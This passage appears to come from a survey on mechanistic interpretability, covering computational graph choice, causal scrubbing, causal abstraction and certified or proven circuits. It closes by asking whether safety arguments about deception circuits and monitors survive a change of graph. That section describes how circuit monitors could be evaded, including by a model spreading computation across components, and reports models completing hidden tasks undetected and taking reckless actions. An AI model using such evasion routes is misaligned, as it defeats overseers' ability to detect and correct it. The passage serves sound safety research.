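The output is now y = (u + v) / √2, so the circuit needs both nodes. For example, if h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, then y = 3 in either graph, but setting v to zero lowers y to 2.

The analyst draws the second graph by rotating the weights that write to the layer and applying the opposite rotation to the weights that read from it. The two rotations cancel, so the network's behaviour does not change. An output equal to u would need one node in the rotated graph and two in the original, which reverses the comparison. The rules for splitting nodes do not help here, because u and v are not parts of h1 or h2.

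### Why some bases are less arbitrary

The rotation works because nothing acts on the coordinates separately between writing and reading, as a nonlinear function such as ReLU would. If h1 = 1 and h2 = −1, applying ReLU gives 1 and 0, and rotating the result gives u = v = 0.71. Rotating first gives u = 0 and v = 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, the analyst can no longer rotate the weights on both sides and keep a simple graph. Each rotated node would have to take in both coordinates, undo the rotation, apply ReLU and rotate again, whereas each neuron's activation in the original graph depends only on its own input.

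This makes neurons a less arbitrary choice of nodes inside an MLP block, in line with Arora and colleagues' results. It gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates for the residual stream, because components read from and write to the stream linearly.

It also leaves open whether the network's concepts correspond to its neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses. The privileged bases hypothesis is that neurons are the natural units of information. The linear representation hypothesis is that information lies along directions or in flat subspaces, with single neurons only a special case. The non-linear hypothesis is that the encoding can take any form. The evidence for privileged bases is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations aligned with individual neurons. There is strong evidence that networks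 encode some concepts non-linearly. Learning the units from data still leaves a choice of units, because sparse features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity either, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes.

### Causal scrubbing

An analyst can also work with whichever graph is convenient and test a precise hypothesis about it. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a general method for this. A hypothesis consists of a graph that computes the model's behaviour, a second graph of human-readable steps, and a correspondence that assigns each step to a node of the first graph. The method replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

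Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The analyst believes that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the two checks with OR, and node C is irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true.
2. Draw another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4), to stand in for the first when computing D.
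3. For this input, A should be true and B false. Compute A from a random input whose first number is greater than 3, and B from one whose second number is not.
4. Compute everything that should be irrelevant, including C, from random inputs.
5. Run the model with this mixture of activations, repeat many times, and compare the average loss with the original model's.

Every route to the output can therefore carry a different input, as in the path tree. Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

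They tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, then added claims about how those heads compute it. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with details about two of the heads, 84% with details about the third instead, and 72% with both sets of details. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they have more ways to fail. Testing the most detailed one meant mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later suggested that few researchers had adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he thought was fair.

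### Rewriting the graph before the test

Causal scrubbing does not favour the graph in which programmers wrote the model. The analyst may substitute any graph that gives the same output on every input in the dataset. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lists some common rewrites:

- Duplicate a node that later components use in different ways.
- Merge several nodes that compute one feature.
- Split an activation into its part along a chosen direction and the remainder.
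- Split an activation into a predicted value and the error of the prediction.

The analyst in the rotation example could therefore make either h1 or u a node.

Some permitted rewrites explain nothing. For example, an analyst can replace the human-readable graph with a lookup table that lists the right output for every input. The behaviour under study is usually the model's loss, so if the model never makes a mistake, its loss is zero on every input and the analyst can replace its whole graph with the constant zero. Redwood Research accept both consequences. They designed the method to check whether a hypothesis is faithful, and they leave it to the analyst to propose one worth checking.

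The freedom to rewrite a graph also affects how random inputs are chosen. If a node has several irrelevant inputs, all of them are computed from the same random example. Otherwise the score would depend on whether the analyst had drawn an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. Sampling every irrelevant node separately would not be a well-defined test, since an equivalent graph can have different nodes. Using the same example only partly solves the problem, because the irrelevant inputs of two different nodes still come from different examples unless the analyst specifies otherwise in the hypothesis.

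### Hypotheses with the same outputs

A common objection to causal scrubbing is that it cannot distinguish hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour. For example, a hypothesis with a single node labelled "sorts the list" gets the same score whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort, even though the two algorithms take different steps.

An analyst can tell apart graphs that compute the same function by giving the hypothesis more internal nodes. Suppose a model adds three numbers, a, b and c, by computing a + b and then adding c. A hypothesis with one node for the whole sum passes the test. A rival hypothesis is that the model first computes b + c and then adds a. Under this hypothesis, the intermediate sum for the input (1, 2, 3) is 5, so the test may take it from any other input where b + c = 5, such as (9, 4, 1). But the model's intermediate node holds a + b, which is 13 for that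 input. The remaining number should be a = 1, so the test may take it from (1, 7, 8), where the model supplies c = 8. The output is then 13 + 8 = 21 instead of 6, so the rival hypothesis fails.

This reply is right, but the test checks only which inputs a node treats alike. A node that computes 1/b and a node that computes b group the inputs the same way, so no replacement can reveal which of the two the model uses. The test also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. Redwood Research prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but do not define how to measure specificity.

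Hypotheses with different outputs can also pass, because the test compares average losses. Suppose a model should output the XOR of two random bits but always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. An analyst who wrongly believes that only the second bit matters will replace the first at random, and the model will still be right half the time. Comparing the losses on each input would expose the mistake.

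### How many explanations pass at once

In very small networks, researchers can count every explanation that passes a test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They searched for explanations first from circuits to algorithms, then from algorithms to locations in the network.

| What they searched for | Condition for success | Number found |
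|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone gives every right answer | 85 |
| Interpretations of a circuit | Every neuron acts as a logic gate, consistently with its inputs | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Locations for two candidate algorithms | Swapping in values from another input changes the network's answer as it changes the algorithm's | 159 |

One circuit can have many interpretations because an analyst must decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron that computes x1 + x2 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. Both candidate algorithms had perfect matches in the network, so the tests did not determine which one the network uses.

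When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These are undercounts because the researchers skipped the least sparse circuits.

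The researchers required the 85 circuits to be perfectly accurate but not minimal, so some may contain others. But they found that keeping only the sparsest explanations would still have left more than one. A network trained on a single easy task may also have more spare capacity than usual. When the researchers trained networks on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell from one gate to four, then levelled off.

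Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with a larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive counting to pretrained language models, 12 neurons at a time. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba to reach the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the first step alone. This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one, whereas replacing the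 activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer. The experiment shows that different sets of neurons can redirect an answer, so choosing neurons as nodes need not identify a unique set. It does not show that different circuits can produce the same answer.

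Having many explanations would matter less if they all made the same predictions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their different circuits for copying were largely interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven of the analyst's choices, found that the resulting circuits were not. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions.

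### The shortest faithful description

One way to choose among graphs is to prefer the simplest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, do this with minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. They first require an explanation to be faithful within a set tolerance, both for the whole model and for each component it explains. Among the explanations that qualify, they choose the shortest. The length of a graph is

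L(graph) = L(wiring) + the sum of L(component) over all components.

Splitting a complicated component into simple ones shortens the description of the components but adds wiring that must also be described. Gauderis and colleagues call a rewrite compressive if it preserves the model's function without increasing the total description length. They also count the bits needed to relate the components to human concepts. A compressive rewrite improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in the graph as it adds to this second count.

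Preferring the shortest description rules out most lookup tables. Listing a model's answers to a million prompts takes far more bits than describing a short algorithm. For XOR, which has only four possible inputs, a table might still be the shortest description.

Which graph gives the shorter description also depends on how much of the network the analyst describes. In the rotation example, y = h1 takes one edge in the original graph and two in the rotated one. Suppose nine other outputs each equal u. The original graph then needs 1 + 18 = 19 edges for all ten outputs, and the rotated graph needs 2 + 9 = 11. If every edge counts equally, the rotated graph is the shorter description of the layer, even though its circuit for y is larger.

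Measuring description length also requires a code, which determines how many bits each structure needs. If the analyst gives a structure a prior probability P, its length is −log2 P, so a structure with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Gauderis and colleagues recommend a code that gives short descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They acknowledge that the complexity of an explanation depends on the goals and abilities of the person interpreting it. The analyst must also choose the tolerance and the measure of error. Once the analyst has fixed all three choices, the lengths of two graphs can be compared, though they may be equal.

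### Equivalence through shared implementations

Researchers can avoid choosing one graph by asking whether two models work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, researchers can look for equivalence without first writing down either interpretation.

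They estimate it by making variants of each model, changing only components outside the circuit so that the mechanism should stay the same. They then check whether two variants of one model have more similar internal activations than variants of the two different models do. If p is the share of comparisons in which the variants of the same model are closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

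If the two models are indistinguishable, p is about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If variants of the same model are closer in 90% of comparisons, the score is 0.2. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into the other's. A rotation is linear, so redrawing a layer with u and v instead of h1 and h2 would not make a model look different by this measure.

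They first tested the method on models with known mechanisms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs used sorting and two used counting. From each program they produced 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between models built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between models built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so the score also reflects how closely related two mechanisms are.

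They then measured congruity on IOI in models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with the earlier findings, but differences between the families that are unrelated to IOI could also make their activations less similar. The test on known programs is therefore stronger evidence that the score tracks mechanisms.

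Sun and Toneva still need a graph, because they must know which components lie outside the circuit to make variants. Their definition also requires a fixed level of detail. If an interpretation is a single node that computes the whole function, all models with the same outputs implement it and are equivalent, but if it is the circuit itself with every value specified, only an exact copy implements it. Sun and Toneva show that defining equivalence without a fixed level leads to pathological results.

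### Causal abstraction and its critics

Méloux and colleagues counted matches between algorithms and networks based on the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as first translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

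Researchers usually test this by swapping values between inputs. For example, the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should end with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues test an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Replacing this variable's value with the one from a prompt where the giver is named first changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". The researchers make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

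Researchers use an alignment map to find the part of the network that corresponds to the variable. The map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. It must be reversible so that researchers can change those coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations. Many researchers learn a rotation, which means searching for the basis in which the algorithm fits best.

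Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The map itself can then perform the algorithm's computation, by identifying the inputs from the activations and choosing new activations that lead to the desired answer.

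The problem also arises in practice. With a flexible non-linear map, the IOI algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy, although these models cannot do the task. It could also be matched to trained models too small to have learned the task. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A linear map therefore makes the test informative, but analysts who use one must assume that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a more flexible map could capture information that a linear one misses, but might also find an algorithm that the network does not use.

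Their proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data and applied to new inputs. Their experiments partly fill this gap by measuring accuracy on held-out examples. Causal abstraction remains useful for testing a specific algorithm with a restricted family of maps. The analyst still has to supply the family of maps, the algorithm, and the algorithm's variables, which set the level of description.

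### What equivalent graphs must agree on

Equivalent graphs must give the same output for every input. If each graph also represents the network's internal states, any intervention that both can express must have the same effect in both. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes this condition for reversible translations such as rotations. Intervening on a state and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the original state and then applying the translated intervention.

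The rotation example satisfies this condition, even though the two graphs have different minimal circuits for y. The table starts from h1 = 3 and h2 = 1.

| Intervention | Values of h1 and h2 | Values of u and v | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 1.41 | 3 |
| Set h1 to zero | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0 |
| Set h2 to zero | 3 and 0 | 2.12 and 2.12 | 3 |
| Set v to zero | 2 and 2 | 2.83 and 0 | 2 |

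The two graphs give the same output in every row. They differ only in which interventions count as removing a single node. Setting h2 to zero removes one node from the original graph, but in the rotated graph it changes both u and v by amounts that depend on the input. An analyst who ablates u and v one at a time never sets h2 to zero, and so never discovers that the network can do without it.

Some interventions have no counterpart in a coarser graph. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a heart disease model that might have one variable for total cholesterol or separate variables for LDL and HDL. Setting the total does not specify how much of each a patient has, and the effect on the heart depends on the mixture. Similarly, a graph with one node per attention layer cannot represent the removal of a single head, so it yields no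 prediction about that removal to compare with a finer graph's. A lookup table has no internal nodes and matches the network only in its outputs.

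## Whether safety arguments survive a change of graph

A developer could use a circuit to argue that a model is safe in at least four ways.

- Absence: researchers searched for a circuit for deception and found none, so the model does not deceive.
- Removal: engineers ablated the circuit for a harmful behaviour, so the harm is gone.
- Monitoring: the behaviour must pass through a known circuit, so it is enough to watch that circuit.
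- Prediction: the model works by a known circuit, so it will behave the same way on new inputs.

Redrawing the graph can reveal that a premise of a safety argument was true only in the graph the researchers had chosen, even though it does not change the model or how safe the model is.

### The premises of each argument

| Argument | Premise | Does it depend on the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The test prompts would make a deceptive model deceive | No |
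| Absence | Deception would appear as a circuit of the nodes that researchers searched | Yes |
| Absence | The search would find that circuit | Yes |
| Removal | The circuit can produce the harm by itself | Partly, because components that always stay on may contribute |
| Removal | Nothing else can produce the harm once the circuit is off | Yes |
| Removal | Engineers make the same change in the deployed model as in the tests | No |
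| Monitoring | Every harmful output passes through the circuit | Yes |
| Monitoring | The monitor can tell harmful activity in the circuit from harmless activity | Yes, because large nodes mix many signals |
| Prediction | The circuit describes how the model handles the tested inputs | Yes |
| Prediction | The model uses the same circuit on new inputs | Yes |

Minimality by itself supports none of these four arguments, because a circuit with no superfluous parts can still leave out a second route to the same behaviour. Each argument needs some form of completeness, and the argument about removal needs complement completeness.

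### Two routes to one harmful output

Suppose a model produces a harmful output whenever route P or route Q is active, and both are active on every prompt in the test set. The model still produces the output with only P intact, so {P} is a faithful circuit. It is also minimal in all four senses defined earlier, since P is its only node and removing P when Q is already off stops the output. But ablating P in the full model leaves Q running, so the harmful output continues. To stop it, an engineer must ablate a blocking set, which includes at least one node from every faithful circuit. Here the only blocking set is {P, Q}.

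Other analysts might draw a different graph of the same model. One could merge P and Q into a single node, R. Another could split P into P1 and P2. P might need both parts to work, or either one might be enough.

| Graph | Subset-minimal circuits | Smallest blocking sets | Effect of ablating one minimal circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q separate | {P} and {Q} | {P, Q} | Harm continues |
| P and Q merged into R | {R} | {R} | Harm stops |
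| P split, both parts necessary | {P1, P2} and {Q} | {P1, Q} and {P2, Q} | Harm continues |
| P split, either part enough | {P1}, {P2} and {Q} | {P1, P2, Q} | Harm continues |

The analyst who uses R would correctly conclude that ablating the circuit removes the harm, since ablating R switches off both routes. But R probably has other functions, and an engineer who disables only part of R to preserve them could leave one route active.

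If both parts of P are necessary, the smallest circuit is {Q}, so an analyst who reports only the smallest circuit would never mention P. If either part is enough, an engineer might ablate P1 and Q, believing that this disables both original routes, but P2 would still produce the harm.

All of these analysts would find, however, that switching off everything in P and Q stops the harm.

Barez and colleagues list this kind of mistake among the risks of interpretability. In their example, a report concludes that developers have completely removed the circuit for deceptive behaviour, but a backup pathway emerges after the removal. They class such false confidence as a current risk rather than a future one. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real, harmless example of such a pathway.

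### Sufficiency and necessity

Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour on test examples but still incomplete, because it may miss unusual cases, redundant pathways or context-dependent variations. They propose separate scores for sufficiency (the share of the full model's performance that remains with only the circuit active) and necessity (the share lost after ablating the circuit). These resemble the scores for faithfulness and complement completeness, except that a perfect necessity score is 1 while a perfect complement completeness score is 0.

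In the two-route example, "performance" is the share of prompts on which the model produces the harmful output. On the analyst's test set, where both routes are always active, {P} has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, so an analyst who reported only sufficiency would miss the problem.

Now suppose the model produces 100 harmful outputs in ordinary use. Both routes are active for 60 of them, only P for 25, and only Q for 15.

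| Circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity | Harmful outputs that a monitor on the circuit would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | 0.85 | 0.25 | 85 |
| {Q} | 0.75 | 0.15 | 75 |
| {P, Q} or {R} | 1 | 1 | 100 |

A monitor on P would have caught every harmful output in the analyst's test set, but it misses 15 of the 100 here. An analyst who relies on {P} to predict the model's behavior would be wrong about the same 15, because they would expect the model to behave safely when P is inactive.

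### What a failed search can establish

If a model visibly deceives people on the test prompts, a faithful circuit for that behaviour always exists, because the whole network is one. The absence argument is therefore mainly useful when researchers cannot tell from the output whether the model is deceptive, for example when a false answer could be deliberate or a mistake. They then have to recognise deception from the components, and the graph determines which components they examine.

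Suppose 400 neurons in one MLP block each add 0.01 to the logit difference in favour of a false answer, for a total of 4. A search that discards every neuron with an effect below 0.05 would discard all 400 and find no mechanism. If the whole block were one node, ablating it would remove the full effect. But merging parts into a larger node can also hide their effects, because two parts with opposite effects can cancel.

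Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem of partial coverage with an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. Such a circuit could still be in the remaining 70%. In another of their examples, a safety team examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that contributes to deception. The team could have missed a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding label.

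Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the 30% in the first example requires a way to measure coverage. Any such percentage would also depend on the graph.

A search in a replacement model provides even weaker evidence. The original model can reach the same output by a different mechanism, so it may contain a deception circuit that the replacement lacks. Barez and colleagues write that finding no deception mechanism in a replacement model is "far from a useful guarantee". Part of such a mechanism could also be in the error nodes.

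They recommend that researchers state the coverage and limitations of their tools and word negative findings precisely. For example, researchers should not write that no deception circuit exists, but that they found none among the nodes and edges whose attribution scores were in the top 10%. This wording is clearly better, but readers would still need to know what the nodes were. A fuller statement might be: "We searched the attention heads of this model, with token positions merged and all MLP blocks left on. Using resample ablation on 500 prompts, we found no head that changed the rate of false answers by more than 1%."

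### Monitoring and prediction on new inputs

Barez and colleagues describe how a circuit monitor might work. As the model writes each token, software identifies the active features and builds a graph of how they influence one another. A separate monitoring model inspects the graph. If it finds a dangerous pattern, it pauses the output and flags it for human review. Such a monitor might detect deceptive reasoning that is not visible in the output.

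The premise that every harmful output passes through the monitored circuit can become false after the analysis, even if the monitor stays the same. People who know which circuit is monitored can look for prompts that do not activate it, such as prompts that activate only Q in the two-route example. Barez and colleagues also suggest that a capable model might learn to evade analysis by spreading a computation over more components or using a different circuit with the same effect.

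Learned features can also be unreliable because they depend on wording. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences while trying to preserve their meaning, and compared the most active features before and after. In five families of language models, replacing a single word with a synonym often changed many of these features, and rephrasing the whole sentence changed more. A monitor that depends on particular features could therefore flag one version of a request and miss another.

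Some of the change may reflect a real difference in the model's computation. Single-word replacements changed the model's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used formal verification to bound the difference between a replacement network and the part of the model it imitates. They found substantial differences, which they could reduce by training the replacement network with verification in mind.

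Attention heads with the same label can respond differently to small changes. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had both labelled duplicate token heads. They checked whether each head would provably keep attending most to the same token when the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly. At one size of change, they could prove this on all 60 IOI prompts for one head but on only 1 of the 60 for the other.

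A head's attention may not shift even when the proof fails, since the verifier may have overestimated the possible range. The changes were also much smaller than replacing a word. Still, two heads that look alike in a circuit diagram may not be equally safe for predictions about new inputs.

### What safety cases and system cards rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates the maximum strength of interpretability arguments as moderate, compared with strong for arguments based on reasoning that a model has to write out. One reason is that interpretability methods may lack the resolution to catch unintended reasoning. Resolution depends partly on node size, so this objection applies to the choice of graph.

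Other proposals from the same year are similarly cautious. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that mechanistic interpretability had not yet meaningfully strengthened any argument that a system was safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches arguments that a model is not secretly pursuing harmful goals. These arguments all depend on several assumptions, and the paper notes that scientists do not agree on what evidence would validate those assumptions.

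*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety cases should identify every simplification and show that it is "true enough" for the decision. This standard suits computational graphs well. In the two-route example, the merged node R is true enough for deciding whether to ablate the whole node, but not for deciding whether to disable half of it. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that developers do not currently make these available.

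Developers report the results of tests on new models in system cards. The main alignment evidence summarised in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour and from monitoring its use. The card lists analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the assessment. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of long-horizon strategic deception. It also reports that the model is unusually good at completing hidden tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

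An earlier document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, similarly groups its evidence into background expectations, training monitoring and the model's relevant capabilities, such as its ability to keep secrets and to reason without revealing how.

Anthropic does use interpretability for narrower claims. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, a secondary summary, reports that for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradients to find features that influenced the model's behaviour. These features came from a sparse autoencoder at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A different layer or autoencoder might give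 different features, so these findings are more sensitive to the choice of nodes than the behavioural tests are.

OpenAI also relies mainly on training, behavioural evaluations and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra. The news outlet Transformer reports that the company regards the model's underlying alignment as its main protection against harm from misalignment, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an additional layer. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before internal use, and then monitors everything the model does, including this reasoning.

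An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Behavioural tests therefore have a coverage problem too. They depend on the inputs and on what the testers can observe, though not on the choice of computational graph.

### Proofs about behaviour

Researchers can also use a graph to prove a statement that does not mention the graph. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers with one layer and one attention head that find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63.

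Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on accuracy from a model's weights. For each program C, they proved that

C(weights) ≤ the model's average accuracy over all possible inputs

for any model with this architecture. Running the program on a trained model's weights therefore gives a guarantee for that model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case bound on its performance.

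The simplest proof tests all 16.8 million possible inputs, so it needs no explanation of how the models work. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues studied the models and found that the attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They separated each model into the calculation that determines where the head attends, the calculation that copies numbers, and a direct path around the head.

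With this decomposition, they had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For an input such as 12, 40, 7, 25, the program checks simpler sequences that contain the largest number (40), the final number (25) and at most one of the others. If the model is right on all of these, it is provably right on the original input too. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

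| Proof | Average proven accuracy across 151 models | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a method for bounding sums more tightly | 34.9% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues describe the proofs as a form of pessimal ablation. They assume that the unexplained parts of a model take the values that would do the most damage, rather than replacing them with zero, a mean or values from another prompt. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead by 5. If the unexplained part can reduce this lead by at most 3, the answer is certain to be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the proof must count the answer as wrong, even if the model always gets it right in practice.

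A poor explanation therefore gives a weak bound on the model's accuracy, not a false one. Two researchers could decompose the same model differently, and one could prove that its accuracy is at least 70% while the other proves that it is at least 95%. Both statements would be true, and anyone could use the stronger one without accepting either decomposition as the right description of the model.

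The same approach would expose the missing route in the earlier example. A researcher who had explained only P would have to assume that Q could be active, so a proof that the model never produces the harmful output would fail until the researcher also accounted for Q.

### Limits of the proofs

Worst-case assumptions give looser bounds as unexplained parts accumulate. If ten errors of 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting bound was trivial. They expect this to be a problem in larger networks, where there may be no short explanation of why errors don't build up.

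A bound on average accuracy can also allow many failures. Proving that a model is right on at least 95.31% of 16.8 million inputs does not rule out errors on about 787,000 of them, and a dangerous behaviour might need only one. Researchers could instead try to prove a bound on the harmful behaviour itself, but they would first need to define it formally, which is easy for finding the largest number but much harder for deception.

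Later researchers have extended the method to other small networks. Gross and colleagues' models had no MLP blocks, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and formally analyses how an MLP block performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a broader family of mathematical operations. For a substantial fraction of its networks, the proven accuracy was close to the true accuracy.

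The history of those networks shows why such a test is useful. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers proposed one explanation of the networks, then others argued that it was incomplete and proposed a second. The 2024 study found both incomplete and combined them in a broader account. By converting an explanation into a bound, researchers can measure what it still leaves out.

A proof can also apply to a different network from the one people want to use. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verified circuits in a modified model about the size of GPT-2. Somani removed the model's normalisation, replaced selected attention heads with short programs and adjusted how the model used their outputs. The constructed circuit for closing quotation marks needed only three edges, whereas an exact circuit for a similar task with brackets needed all 144 heads. Somani states that the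 guarantees cover the modified model on a specified set of inputs, not the original model.

### Certificates for one graph

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a different kind of guarantee. They address the problem that a search can return a different circuit after small changes to the examples used to find it. Their method works with many existing search algorithms:

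1. Delete each example from the data set with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 random selections.
4. Include a component if the search keeps it in more than a share τ of runs, exclude it if the search rejects it in more than τ, and otherwise abstain.

The calculation allows for the uncertainty of using a finite number of runs. Components on which the method abstains are left out of the final circuit. With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component then stays the same after up to r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

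r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the result before rounding is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting examples more often can extend the guarantee to more changes, as long as enough data remain for the search to work.

The certified circuits were often smaller. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 12.9% of the edges were enough for perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for the original search method. In an image model's circuit for digital watches, the certification method abstained on neurons that mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches.

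Anani and colleagues also report large gains in accuracy on unusual images, but these are less relevant to safety arguments. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy and the full model 7%. However, each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails also behaves differently from the model, so it may be a poor basis for predicting the model's mistakes.

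The guarantee holds for one graph and one search algorithm. In the two-route example, if the algorithm always tries to remove Q first, it will return {P} every time, so the method will certify that P belongs in the circuit and that Q does not. But ablating the certified circuit still leaves the harm in place.

If the search algorithm instead keeps route P in half the runs and route Q in the other half, the method will abstain on both. The certified circuit will contain neither route, even though the model needs one of them to produce the harm. If P and Q were merged into a single component R, the algorithm would keep R in every run and the certified circuit would include it.

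Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour. The certificates make a search more repeatable, which helps researchers compare results, but they do not establish any of the four safety arguments. The guarantees that Hadad and colleagues obtained by verification also apply only to circuits in a particular graph.

### When a tested intervention is enough

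One reply to these concerns is that engineers often need only a change to the model that works, not a complete circuit. If ablating some components stops a harmful behaviour and leaves useful abilities intact, it may not matter whether those components are minimal, complete or even the best description of the mechanism.

Barez and colleagues give a version of this argument. They note that complete understanding may be impractical, and that partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general AI services. They think developers should usually be able to release such a service if it meets clearly defined practical standards, with exceptions such as high-stakes uses.

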